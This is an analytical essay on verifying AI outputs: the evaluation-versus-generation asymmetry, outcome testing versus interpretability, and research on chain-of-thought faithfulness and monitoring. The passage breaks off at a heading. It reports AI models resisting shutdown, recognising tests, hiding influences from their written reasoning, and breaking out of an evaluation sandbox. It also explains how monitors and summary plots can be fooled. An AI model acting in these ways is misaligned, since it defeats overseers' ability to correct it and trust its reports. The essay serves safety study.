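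Jan Leike, who was then working on alignment at OpenAI, argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that in many domains evaluating something is easier than producing it. Football fans can see who is winning a match they could not play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could not build. He hopes that people can therefore leave much of the research on AI safety to AI systems and concentrate on evaluating it.

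The clearest support comes from mathematics. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, describes multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. Leike notes that most computer scientists believe the same gap exists for a large class of problems known as NP. These are roughly the problems for which someone with the right evidence can quickly confirm that the answer is yes. But because NP includes only problems that can be checked this way, it can't show that most problems are easy to check.

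Leike's evidence from academic research is closer to the work he wants to delegate. A paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. In an experiment, separate committees still agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random, roughly the usual rate, would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). The committees clearly did better than chance, but they could agree about a paper and both be wrong.

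John Wentworth, an independent researcher, rejects the claim that people can usually verify solutions easily. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he attributes this belief to Christiano and gives it a probability of about zero. He writes that when he researches an ordinary thing in his house, he usually finds that it has a flaw he had not noticed. Buyers don't notice either, so manufacturers have little reason to fix it. He and Christiano had already argued at length about whether single-hose portable air conditioners are a bad product, which is some evidence that appliances are hard to judge.

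In the comments, Wentworth gives the example of choosing the fridge that would be best by his own long-term values. He could not write down an exact test for this, as one can for prime numbers. Even if an AI gave him a supposed proof that one fridge was best, he could not check it, because he does not understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof describes them correctly.

One commenter replied that a buyer only needs a fridge that improves his life, not the best possible fridge. That is a fair answer, and it fits Leike's claim that checking is easier than making. Wentworth would certainly find it harder to build a good fridge than to choose one. But reviewers also need enough time and knowledge to do the checking. Suppose that people would need 10,000 years of work to find a plan and 100 years to check it, and that reviewers have one year. Checking is a hundred times easier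 than finding, but the reviewers still cannot do it.

Leike recognises several exceptions. It is easier for a person to write their own signature than for others to tell whether it is genuine. Results designed to fool a reviewer may also be much harder to evaluate than honest ones. For example, an AI system could plant a hidden flaw in another model by controlling the random numbers in its training, and a reviewer who did not know this trick would miss it in the code. Leike also says that if code is too dangerous to run before review, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. These cases are close to the conditions Yudkowsky has in mind, so the two disagree less about them than about how much useful work people can get from AI systems while avoiding them.

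### Which results the argument covers

How hard a result is to check depends on what the reviewer wants to know. Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a team of engineers takes years to write a website like Instagram, but anybody can quickly check whether it works. Wentworth asks how a client could know that the app code a contractor delivers has no security holes. The client can see that the app works by trying it, but has to rule out every possible attack to show that it is secure. Judging whether a result is beneficial is more like judging security, because one serious unforeseen harm can outweigh all the benefits.

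How easily a reviewer can check a result also depends on what comes with it. Anyone with a computer can make a 2,000-digit number by multiplying two primes. Someone who receives only the number has no known quick way to confirm that it is the product of exactly two primes. If the maker also provides the primes, the check is easy. So an account of how someone produced a result can make an impractical check easy, provided that the reviewer has an exact test to apply.

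Yudkowsky's argument is strong when a plan relies on facts its reviewers don't know, its value depends on effects in the wider world, and nobody can safely try it first. An AI's design for a self-replicating organism that cleans up pollution in the sea would meet all three conditions. Reviewers might follow every step of the design and still not know what the organism would do once released. The argument is even stronger if the system chose the design partly because reviewers would approve of it.

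This view does not apply to a solved cube or a factored number, because people can check those completely without knowing how anyone found them. It doesn't apply to the pneumonia model either, since doctors already knew enough to reject the asthma rule. It also has little bearing on code that people can safely run and then fix when it fails.

Research on AI safety, which Leike wants to delegate, probably includes both kinds of task. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* that some parts seem easier to evaluate than others. Other researchers can repeat an experiment that an AI system reports on an existing model, but if the system argues that a much more capable model, not yet built, will be safe, they can evaluate only the argument.

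## The views that results should be tested, or that several checks should be combined

In outcome testing, people judge an AI system by measuring what happens when they use it, regardless of how it produced its results. Similarly, someone in the thirteenth century could learn what an air conditioner does by switching it on, without knowing any physics. If outcome testing works, a reviewer can find out whether a system is beneficial without understanding its process.

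### The comparison with drugs

A well-known argument for outcome testing comes from medicine. Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, says in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021) that doctors routinely prescribe about 4,900 drugs, and that nobody fully knows how most of them work. Doctors use them because randomised trials have shown that they help patients. Shah would apply the same standard to AI models in medicine, and says that "judicious testing should be enough."

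A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to the drug or to an alternative. The two groups are then alike on average in everything else, so a large enough difference in their outcomes must come from the drug. The trial measures the consequences directly, without examining the AI's computation.

Shah also thinks that an explanation can make people reject a good result. He describes a model that predicts hospital deaths partly from facts such as a visit by a priest. The visit doesn't cause the death, so a doctor who sees this reasoning may stop trusting the model. But when a patient has a day to live, the useful response is to call the family. Shah says the staff only need to know, for that purpose, that the model was right nine of the last ten times it made this prediction.

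The philosopher Alex John London made a fuller case in 2019, which Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard recount in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before they understood how it relieves pain. Because less accurate models put patients at risk, he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless something offsets that risk.

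London adds that medical explanations are often wrong. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they thought this would stop the cancer from returning. Trials later showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene, which many expected to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because more of them were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group. A reviewer who read the reasoning behind either treatment could easily have approved it.

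London accepts that explanations deserve more weight in fields with better theories. Structural engineers know enough about loads and materials to predict how a new bridge will behave and to justify its design. Medicine has few theories that good, so he would limit each AI system to the specific decisions it has been tested for.

In the asthma case, London says the pneumonia model was right about the risk of death under usual care, and that its developers should not have expected it to show who could safely be treated at home. His testing requirement would have protected the asthmatics, because nobody had tested a policy of treating low-scoring patients at home. However, somebody has to notice that a new use differs from the tested one, and in the 1990s project the team questioned the new use because of a rule they could read.

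Another philosopher, Maya Krishnan, questions whether interpretability is a clear goal. Pedeferri (2021), in *Against Interpretability*, summarises her 2020 paper as arguing that people who ask for an understandable system may want to understand its prediction, its inner workings or the justification for the prediction, and that understanding one may not mean understanding the others. For example, an accurate description of a person's neurons firing doesn't help someone who asks why that person gave an answer. Hatherley and colleagues disagree with London about much else, but they also distinguish an explanation of why a system reached a judgement from a reason to think the judgement is good.

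Krishnan advises pursuing the goals that people want interpretability for, such as fairness and reliability, by whatever method works. A lender worried about discrimination, for example, could compare how its model treats otherwise similar applicants from different groups. Krishnan doesn't claim to have shown that people should abandon interpretability, and the lender would still need some way to think of the right comparison.

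Shah makes an exception for systems that automatically refuse people job interviews, bail, loans, health care programmes or housing. He thinks the law should require a causal explanation of these decisions, to ensure they are fair. A test might show that a lending system does well on average, but an applicant refused because of a false record needs to know what the system relied on.

### What doctors do with a result

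Hatherley and colleagues object to London's inference from accuracy to benefit, not to all opaque systems. An accurate diagnosis helps nobody until a doctor acts on it, and doctors do not treat a program's advice as they treat their own judgement. Psychologists have found that people often keep rejecting a program's advice even after seeing the program perform well, a habit they call algorithm aversion. It is especially common among experts in the relevant field, people who have seen the program make a mistake, and people who find the program opaque.

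A less accurate model could therefore do more good if doctors were more willing to use it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that doctors working alone choose the right treatment for 75% of patients. An opaque model is right for 90%, but doctors follow it only half the time, so 82.5% of patients get the right treatment. A readable model is right for 86% and doctors follow it nine times out of ten, so 84.9% of patients get the right treatment.

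This calculation assumes that doctors are no more likely to follow the model when it is right than when it is wrong. A good explanation might help them recognize when it is wrong, which would strengthen the case for the readable model. But explanations can also lead people to accept a model's mistakes, as experiments on over-reliance have found.

Accuracy also matters less for some uses. Hatherley and colleagues cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted a program only to draw their attention to suspicious parts of an image. They would examine those parts themselves, so the program "doesn't have to be very accurate".

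A trial could settle most of this. Researchers could give one group of doctors the opaque model and another the readable one, then compare how many of their patients recover. The results would include the effects of distrust, misreading and over-reliance without anyone having to explain them. So the objection is a good one to measuring a model's accuracy alone, but not to testing outcomes, and London himself asks for trials that measure effects on patients. Hatherley and colleagues have a stronger argument about the present, since they find little evidence yet that even very accurate medical systems improve patients' health.

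The philosopher Thomas Grote takes a position between the two. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, he argues that opacity is a problem to the extent that it undermines efforts to make sure a model works beyond the data it was built from, or to help doctors make good decisions with machines. On this account, whether a hospital needs a readable model depends on the model and the hospital, and a test in one hospital may not show whether another needs one.

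### Segerie's case against looking inside

The same question applies on a larger scale to large language models, since people use them for so many things. Segerie (2023) argues in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that for almost every safety task proposed for interpretability, another method would probably work better.

Segerie's main example is deception. He thinks that if DeepMind announced it had caught a model deceiving people, its researchers would probably have found out by ordinary prompting. They could also attack the model with inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour, check its answers for inconsistency, or build small deceptive models on purpose and study those. He adds that interpretability has mostly explained what people had already discovered in other ways. For instance, researchers who test a model during training can see it suddenly learn to copy repeated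 sequences. They can then look inside the model to find which parts do the copying.

Segerie also doubts that inspectors could make a model safe by listing its features and looking for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to pictures of guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that only recognises guns. No feature is good or bad by itself, because harm depends on how the parts work together and on what the system does in the world. He argues that even complete understanding would leave risks, just as atomic bombs are still dangerous although people fully understand how they work.

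The weak form withstands this criticism. Segerie says he deliberately erred on the side of strong claims, and Lindsey and colleagues' tracing experiments and the planted-fault exercise Amodei describes show that the tools have improved since he wrote. The alternatives he favours include having models reason in plain English so that people can read their reasoning. That is process-level understanding, so he is rejecting one way of understanding AI systems rather than understanding in general. He also exempts small interpretable models, such as the one for pneumonia.

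### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that each use of a system has the same probability p of causing a serious harm, independently of every other use. The probability that n tests show no harm is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the harm rate p is large, a clean record is very unlikely. Statisticians usually set the threshold at 5%, so the highest harm rate that is still plausible after a clean record is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n, this rate is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

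| Tests, all without harm | Highest harm rate at 95% confidence | Harms at that rate in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The real rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the tests alone can't show that. How much this matters depends on the harm. For a postal service, misreading a thousand addresses in a million would be a good result, but a thousand deaths in a million uses would be a disaster. Somebody relying on tests alone would need about three million tests without a failure to bring the limit down to one death in a million uses.

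Drug trials have the same weakness. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, about 74% of trials that give the drug to 3,000 people will have no cases. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve a drug. They can withdraw the drug if the reports show serious harm, but by then some patients have already suffered it.

### Harms that tests miss

The 3/n rule also assumes that testers would recognise a harm if it happened. They often can't when the harm is delayed. Doctors began giving the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol to pregnant women in the 1940s, but researchers didn't link it to a rare cancer in daughters exposed in the womb until 1971. A trial that ended when the babies were born would have missed this cancer however many women it included. The same problem arises in Ought's example of a policy whose effects take 30 years to appear.

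Testing for an irreversible harm means risking that harm. Yudkowsky raises this worry about the first critical try, but it can also arise with less powerful systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation meant to test their hacking skills safely.

Tests miss new harms because they do not resemble the conditions in which the system is used. All 4,352 patients in the pneumonia model's test had received the usual care, so testing it on four million more such patients would not have shown what happens to asthmatics who are sent home. Language models are also increasingly able to detect when somebody is evaluating them, as Robert Wiblin notes in an interview recorded in July 2025. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could pass those tests and still behave badly in use.

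A trial of the right policy can still miss a harm if people look only at the average. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that 5% of low-scoring pneumonia patients have asthma, and that a hospital compares admitting low-scoring patients with treating them at home. Home treatment raises the death rate from 1% to 9% among asthmatics but lowers it from 2% to 1.5% among everyone else, because they avoid infections on the ward. The overall death rate falls from 1.95% to about 1.88%. Home treatment would look better overall, although nine times as many asthmatics would die.

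The hospital could discover this by counting asthmatics separately, but only if it thought to do so. With dozens of facts about each patient, it could group the patients in thousands of ways, and some groups would look worse off by chance. Someone who had seen the asthma term in the model would know which group to count, so in this case understanding the model improves the test, though it can't replace it.

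### Combining imperfect checks

Neel Nanda runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. He once hoped the field would fully reverse-engineer AI models, but he told Wiblin that he no longer sees a way to understand them that deeply and reliably. He doesn't think people should expect certainty from other safety methods either. He thinks catching deceptive systems "mediumly reliably" would still be incredibly helpful, and he wants developers to use several methods together. Accident investigators compare this approach to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where the holes are each method's weaknesses and an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up.

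One of Nanda's examples shows how easily people can misread a model's internals. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Asked how to get there, the model gave train directions to Rome, as though the edit had replaced the old fact. But if someone mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model also answered Rome. Nanda thinks the edit had added a new fact strong enough to override the old one, which was still in the model.

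The same mistake can make a behavioural test misleading. A developer might train a model to forget what it knows about biological weapons, then confirm that it no longer answers questions about them. If the training only suppressed the knowledge, Nanda says, someone with full control of the model can quite easily bring it back. The test result would be correct for the model the developer tested, but it would mislead the developer about what other people could do with that model.

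Nanda's team combined the two kinds of evidence when they investigated why a model had interfered with an attempt to shut it down. The behaviour looked like self-preservation, but the model's chain of thought contained a different explanation, that it had been told to solve ten maths problems and could not finish them if it were shut down. Because this might not have been the real reason, the team tested it by changing the instructions. When they told the model that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing the problems, it stopped resisting altogether. The written reasoning had corrected the explanation suggested by the behaviour, but the team needed the test before they could trust it.

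How much a second check adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose that a review of a system's reasoning misses 30% of harmful results and a behavioural test misses 20%. The share that both miss is

P(both miss) = P(review misses) × P(test misses, given that the review misses)

If the checks fail independently, the second factor is 20%, and together they miss 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. But if the review catches none of the harms that the test misses, the second factor rises to two thirds, and together they miss 20%.

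The worse case is realistic for deceptive systems, because a system that can write innocent-looking reasoning may also be able to recognise a test. It can also happen without deception. If neither the reviewers nor the testers know that asthmatics with pneumonia get special care, both may overlook the danger of sending them home. Developers can measure how much their checks overlap on known faults, including ones they planted, but the overlap may differ for faults nobody has thought of.

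Adding more checks does not solve this. Five independent checks that each miss 30% of harms would together miss only about 0.24%. But suppose that none of the checks can detect a particular 5% of harms. If each check still misses 30% overall, and they fail independently on the remaining harms, the five together miss about 5.1%. Nearly all of the missed harms are ones that none of the checks can detect, so a sixth check like the others would make almost no difference.

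Extra checks also produce false alarms. If two independent checks each wrongly flag 10% of harmless results, and either one can block a result, reviewers lose 19% of the harmless results or must spend time clearing them. This favours choosing checks that fail for different reasons over just adding more. Inspecting a model's internals might be worthwhile even if it is less reliable than a behavioural test, provided it catches some problems the test misses.

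### What OpenAI and the European Union ask for

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Thousands of passed tests could be part of a safety case, but the developer would also have to argue that the tests resemble the intended use and that the remaining risk is acceptable.

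OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the later use of a model.

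OpenAI asks for both testing and some understanding. According to the Indian Express, its guidelines advise developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set levels of recognition that block further progress. They also advise against showing a model's written reasoning to automated graders, since a model graded on its reasoning might learn to hide what it is doing. These measures keep both the tests and the written reasoning informative.

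By 18 November OpenAI had gone further. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it has introduced safety cases, and a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and again before public release. OpenAI wants stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and evaluates monitorability, which is how well observers can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. It uses several layers of protection so that it doesn't depend on any one, and says the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on isolation alone.

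OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have since proposed that other developers accept similar rules. They want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. For the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can monitor how the models work. They argue that even a system with the right aims could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. Their proposal leaves open who would enforce the rules.

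Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and medicine, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

Article 14 therefore requires understanding, but not necessarily of the system's internal computations. A doctor might meet much of the requirement by knowing which patients a model has not been shown to work for, and would learn this largely from tests. Article 9 separately requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds they have set in advance.

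Article 86 requires an explanation after a decision, but not testing. It covers decisions that rely on AI systems in most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A person who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation responsible to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This resembles Shah's exception for jobs and loans. An applicant could use the explanation to find and challenge a false record, but the organisation would not have to show that its system does more good than harm.

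An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 14, as the National Law Review reported that month. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. But it depends on the Act's classification of high-risk systems, which the postponement also appears to cover, so people may struggle to use the right before December 2027.

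## Whether the account people read is the process that ran

An applicant who receives an explanation under Article 86 can use it only if it is true, and the same goes for a reviewer who reads a model's chain of thought before acting on its answer. Researchers can rarely compare a whole account with the computation behind it, because they would need to know the computation already. So they usually test one part of the account, by making something they control affect the answer.

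### Planting a hint

A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer. The researcher then asks again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably changed its answer. The chain of thought is faithful on this point if it acknowledges the hint, so

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all answers that switched to the hinted option

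Chen, Benton and colleagues ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so length was not a sign of openness. When training taught models to use hints to earn more reward, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

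Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science. Some hints told the model that it had picked the wrong option in an earlier conversation, and others claimed that somebody had broken into the answer database. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. It found an acknowledgement in 7,161 of 10,276 switched answers, or 69.7%. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's size barely predicted its rate.

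DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice its earlier rate. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that DeepSeek may have updated the model and that the new judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the model, the hints and how acknowledgements are judged, and neither 25% nor 70% is a general rate for language models.

The choice of judge greatly affected the rate. Young also used a method that first searched the reasoning for telltale words like "professor", and asked a panel of models only about the cases where it found none. For the hint about the professor, this method gave a rate of 97.3%, compared with 53.9% when Claude was the judge. The word search accepted any mention of the professor, but Claude had to decide whether the answer relied on the professor's opinion. Many of the chains probably mentioned the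 professor and then presented the answer as the model's own work. A person who read one of those would see the professor mentioned but still get the wrong idea of what decided the answer.

Models acknowledged the hint about a break-in 79.4% of the time, but the hint about an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time. This is somewhat reassuring for a monitor looking for misconduct, since a stolen answer is the more serious matter. A reviewer who wants to know why the model preferred one treatment or applicant has less reason for confidence, because the real reason may be something ordinary that the model doesn't mention.

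In about a tenth of the runs with a written hint (3,115 of 29,880), the answer switched and Claude found no acknowledgement of the hint in the reasoning. A few of those switches may have happened by chance, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge.

People who read only the final answer and any explanation given with it learn much less. By a word search, which is only a rough measure, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's downloadable model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

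The hint test can show that an account leaves something out, but passing it shows only that the account included one planted influence. The account could mention the professor and omit something else that mattered just as much.

### Which steps readers think mattered

Readers may misjudge which parts of a chain of thought affected the answer, even if it contains everything that did. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested this with school mathematics problems that the models always solved.

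They treated each sentence of the reasoning as a step. To find out whether an earlier step s꜀ influenced a later step sₜ, they deleted s꜀, kept everything else before sₜ, and had the model write sₜ again. They switched off the usual randomness, so only the deletion could make a difference. In symbols, sₜ depends on s꜀ if

M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s꜀)

where q is the question, M is the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. Another language model scored the similarity of the two sentences from 0 to 10. Levy and colleagues counted scores of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and left out the cases in between.

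They then recruited 80 people with university degrees and English as their first language. Each person answered 50 questions. Each question showed the reasoning up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked, and the person had to pick the one whose removal would change the target. The question also showed how the changed sentence would begin.

Readers were right 29% of the time on average, when guessing would have given 25%. The best reader scored 48%. Readers did no better if they had scientific training, already knew about this kind of text, or spent longer on a question. On half of the questions, at least 50% of the readers chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only about 40% of the time.

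One of the problems shows how readers could go wrong. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the task is to find how far he runs in total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One of the four marked sentences restates the problem, including the 60 metres, so a sensible reader might well choose it. The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because the model started its next sentence differently without that remark.

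However, the original question also gives the length of a sprint, so the model could still find it there after the restatement is deleted. Deleting one sentence at a time can't reveal the importance of a fact that appears twice. The test also counts a change of method as a change of content. In another problem, the model divides 16 by 4 to find a quarter of it, but after a deletion it starts to multiply 16 by 0.25 instead, which also gives 4.

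Levy and colleagues showed that people are bad at predicting what a model would have written under slightly different conditions. This hardly matters to a reviewer who only wants to check the arithmetic. It matters much more when someone reads a model's reasoning about a loan and concludes that a remark about the applicant's job decided the case, because that is a claim about what influenced the decision. The size of the problem also depends on the model. Readers scored 37.8% on text from DeepSeek-R1 but only 20.9%, worse than guessing, on text from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

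### Tracing a result through a model

Researchers can study a model's internals instead of relying on what it writes. The method behind Lindsey and colleagues' Dallas example produces an attribution graph, which Anthropic describes as a trace of the intermediate steps between one prompt and one response. The points of the graph are the words of the prompt, the possible next words, and the features active in the researchers' copy of the model.

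The researchers draw an arrow from one feature to another if the first contributes to the second. To measure the contribution, they hold fixed the model's attention, which is the part of the computation that determines which earlier words each word draws on. With attention fixed, the contributions simply add up:

input to a feature = Σ (activity of each earlier feature × strength of its connection) + error terms + a constant

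The error terms stand for what the copy did not reproduce. The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers remove the points and arrows that contribute little and group features with similar meanings. In the Dallas example, this leaves a graph small enough for a reader to see the route through Texas.

The method leaves gaps in the account. A large error term means that part of the answer came from something the researchers can't identify. Because they hold attention fixed, the graph also doesn't show why the model drew on one word rather than another, which is sometimes the most interesting part. Lindsey and colleagues drew their published examples from the prompts where the method gave satisfying insight, about a quarter of those they tried. For the rest, the best available tools produced no account that a reviewer could use.

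*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, describes a different way to examine a model's internal processes. The researchers looked for the internal patterns that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does so, and called these patterns together the J-space. If a pattern for France is active there, the model can use it to produce the country's capital, currency or continent. According to Anthropic, the J-space patterns help cause the model's answers on tasks like this.

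Overseers may therefore be able to read some of the reasoning that a model doesn't write down. If a chain of thought never mentioned a planted hint, they could compare it with the patterns that were active when the model chose its answer. But the J-space plays no part in most of what a language model does. When the researchers blocked it, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts, though it lost the ability to do more complex reasoning. An association learned from training data might not appear in the J-space at all if it affects the model's answers the way grammar does.

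### A plot that looks neutral

People who check simpler models, such as those that set insurance prices, often rely on plots instead. A partial dependence plot is supposed to show how a model's predictions vary with one fact about the customer. To find its height at age 20, the software changes every customer's age to 20, leaves their other details alone and averages the model's predictions:

height at age a = (1/n) Σ f(a, zᵢ)

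Here f is the model, n is the number of customers and zᵢ is everything else about customer i. The average includes customers who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old who has been driving for 40 years.

Huang and Hooker, who study insurance and statistics, report that somebody can exploit this to hide discrimination. They alter the model's predictions for the combinations that almost never occur and leave those for real customers nearly unchanged. Suppose, for example, that half of an insurer's customers are 20 years old with one year of driving experience, half are 60 with 40 years of experience, and the model predicts the number of claims per hundred drivers.

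| Age | Years of driving | Real customers | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | Half | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 40 | None | 20 | 10 |
| 60 | 1 | None | 10 | 20 |
| 60 | 40 | Half | 10 | 10 |

For the original model, the plot shows 20 claims at age 20 and 10 at age 60. For the altered model it shows 15 at both ages, so age seems to make no difference. The altered model gives every real customer the same prediction as the original.

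This is a danger with plots that summarise a more complicated model, but not with the pneumonia model, because its graphs are the model. Huang and Hooker think summary plots can mislead even when nobody intends it. They suggest comparing the model's actual predictions for real groups of customers. A regulator who did this in the example would see that the younger drivers still had twice the predicted claims, but would need more than that comparison to decide whether the difference is unfair.

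### Why written reasoning may become less informative

Despite the hint tests, many researchers think the chain of thought is worth watching. A monitor can notice that something is wrong without a complete account of how a model reached its answer, and a plan for a long fraud might show up in many places in the chain of thought.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), argues that on hard enough problems, some of a language model's reasoning must go through the text it writes. The model writes in small pieces, and the computation for each piece passes through a fixed number of layers. If a problem needs more steps in sequence than the layers can carry out, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

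This makes the hint tests a poor guide to hard problems. A model needs hardly any computation to pick the option a professor recommends, so it can do that without mentioning the professor. But the argument doesn't guarantee that people will understand what the model writes, and it applies to fewer problems as models get better at solving them without writing anything down.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found in December 2025 that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, and that longer reasoning made them easier to monitor. Models might learn to shape their reasoning to satisfy a monitor, but OpenAI found in March 2026 that the models of the time struggled to do this.

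AISI was more worried by May. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts and identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. They call the chain of thought the most informative signal monitors now have, but note that it depends on features of current systems that developers could change. For example, today's systems store their memories as text, but future ones might store them as lists of numbers that nobody can read. They don't think tools for examining a model's internals are mature enough to make up for the loss. These are forecasts, and the experts disagreed about some of them, including whether models that reason without text will replace current ones.

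OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined what drives the change by measuring how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what they write in one. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at reasoning without a chain of thought, and some design changes improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their chain of thought.

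OpenAI calls both measures imperfect substitutes for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and a model that can control its reasoning may not tend to hide anything. But both measures suggest the same trend, and OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. This is hard to prevent because one of the causes, predicting text well, is the main thing developers want from initial training. They can't easily give it up to keep the reasoning informative.

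The most direct evidence comes from UK AISI's tests of leading models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that many of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The monitor is typically another AI system, which reads the agent's reasoning and checks its actions (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). It can read far more text than a person can, but it has the same problem as a person if the text leaves out what mattered. Many monitoring techniques are also new, and their limits are still poorly understood (UK AISI, *Technical primer*, 2026).

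### Testing an account against a known process

The dispute over whether accounts are true would be easier to settle if researchers tested them on processes they already knew in full. They could train a model to follow a rule they had written, confirm that it does follow the rule, and then compare its account with the rule. Two numbers would describe the result:

completeness = real influences that the account includes / all real influences

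accuracy = real influences that the account includes / all influences that the account includes

Suppose a lending model bases its decisions on income, debt, missed payments and postcode, but its account lists income, debt and length of employment. Length of employment had no effect. The account has a completeness of 50%, because it lists two of the four actual influences, and an accuracy of about 67%, because two of the three factors it lists had an effect. The omitted postcode could be what makes the decision discriminatory, so researchers would need to look at which influences an account leaves out as well as how many.

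The hint test checks whether an account includes one particular influence. Amodei describes a similar test for tools that examine a model's internals, in which teams looked for a planted fault. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* includes another partial test, which uses problems with known solutions to check whether a model takes a valid route to the answer. This covers more of the reasoning than a hint does, but a model might write out one valid route while its answer comes from another.

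In a fuller test, people would also use the lending model's explanation to predict how its decision would change if the applicant earned less or lived somewhere else. If they kept predicting wrongly, the explanation would be false or incomplete, or they would have misread it. Comparing the explanation with the known rule would show which.

Moving from a model built for the test to one in ordinary use is harder, because nobody has a full list of the influences on it. Researchers could plant many kinds of influence in the larger model and check whether how often it discloses some kinds predicts how often it discloses others. Young's results are discouraging, since GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints 84.9% of the time overall but only 16.7% when the hint was about an earlier conversation.

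## Whether a correct account of the process settles the consequences

If an account passes all of these tests, a reviewer knows exactly how the system reached its result. The reviewer still has to work out what will happen when somebody uses the result, and the account alone may not be enough.

### The argument in symbols

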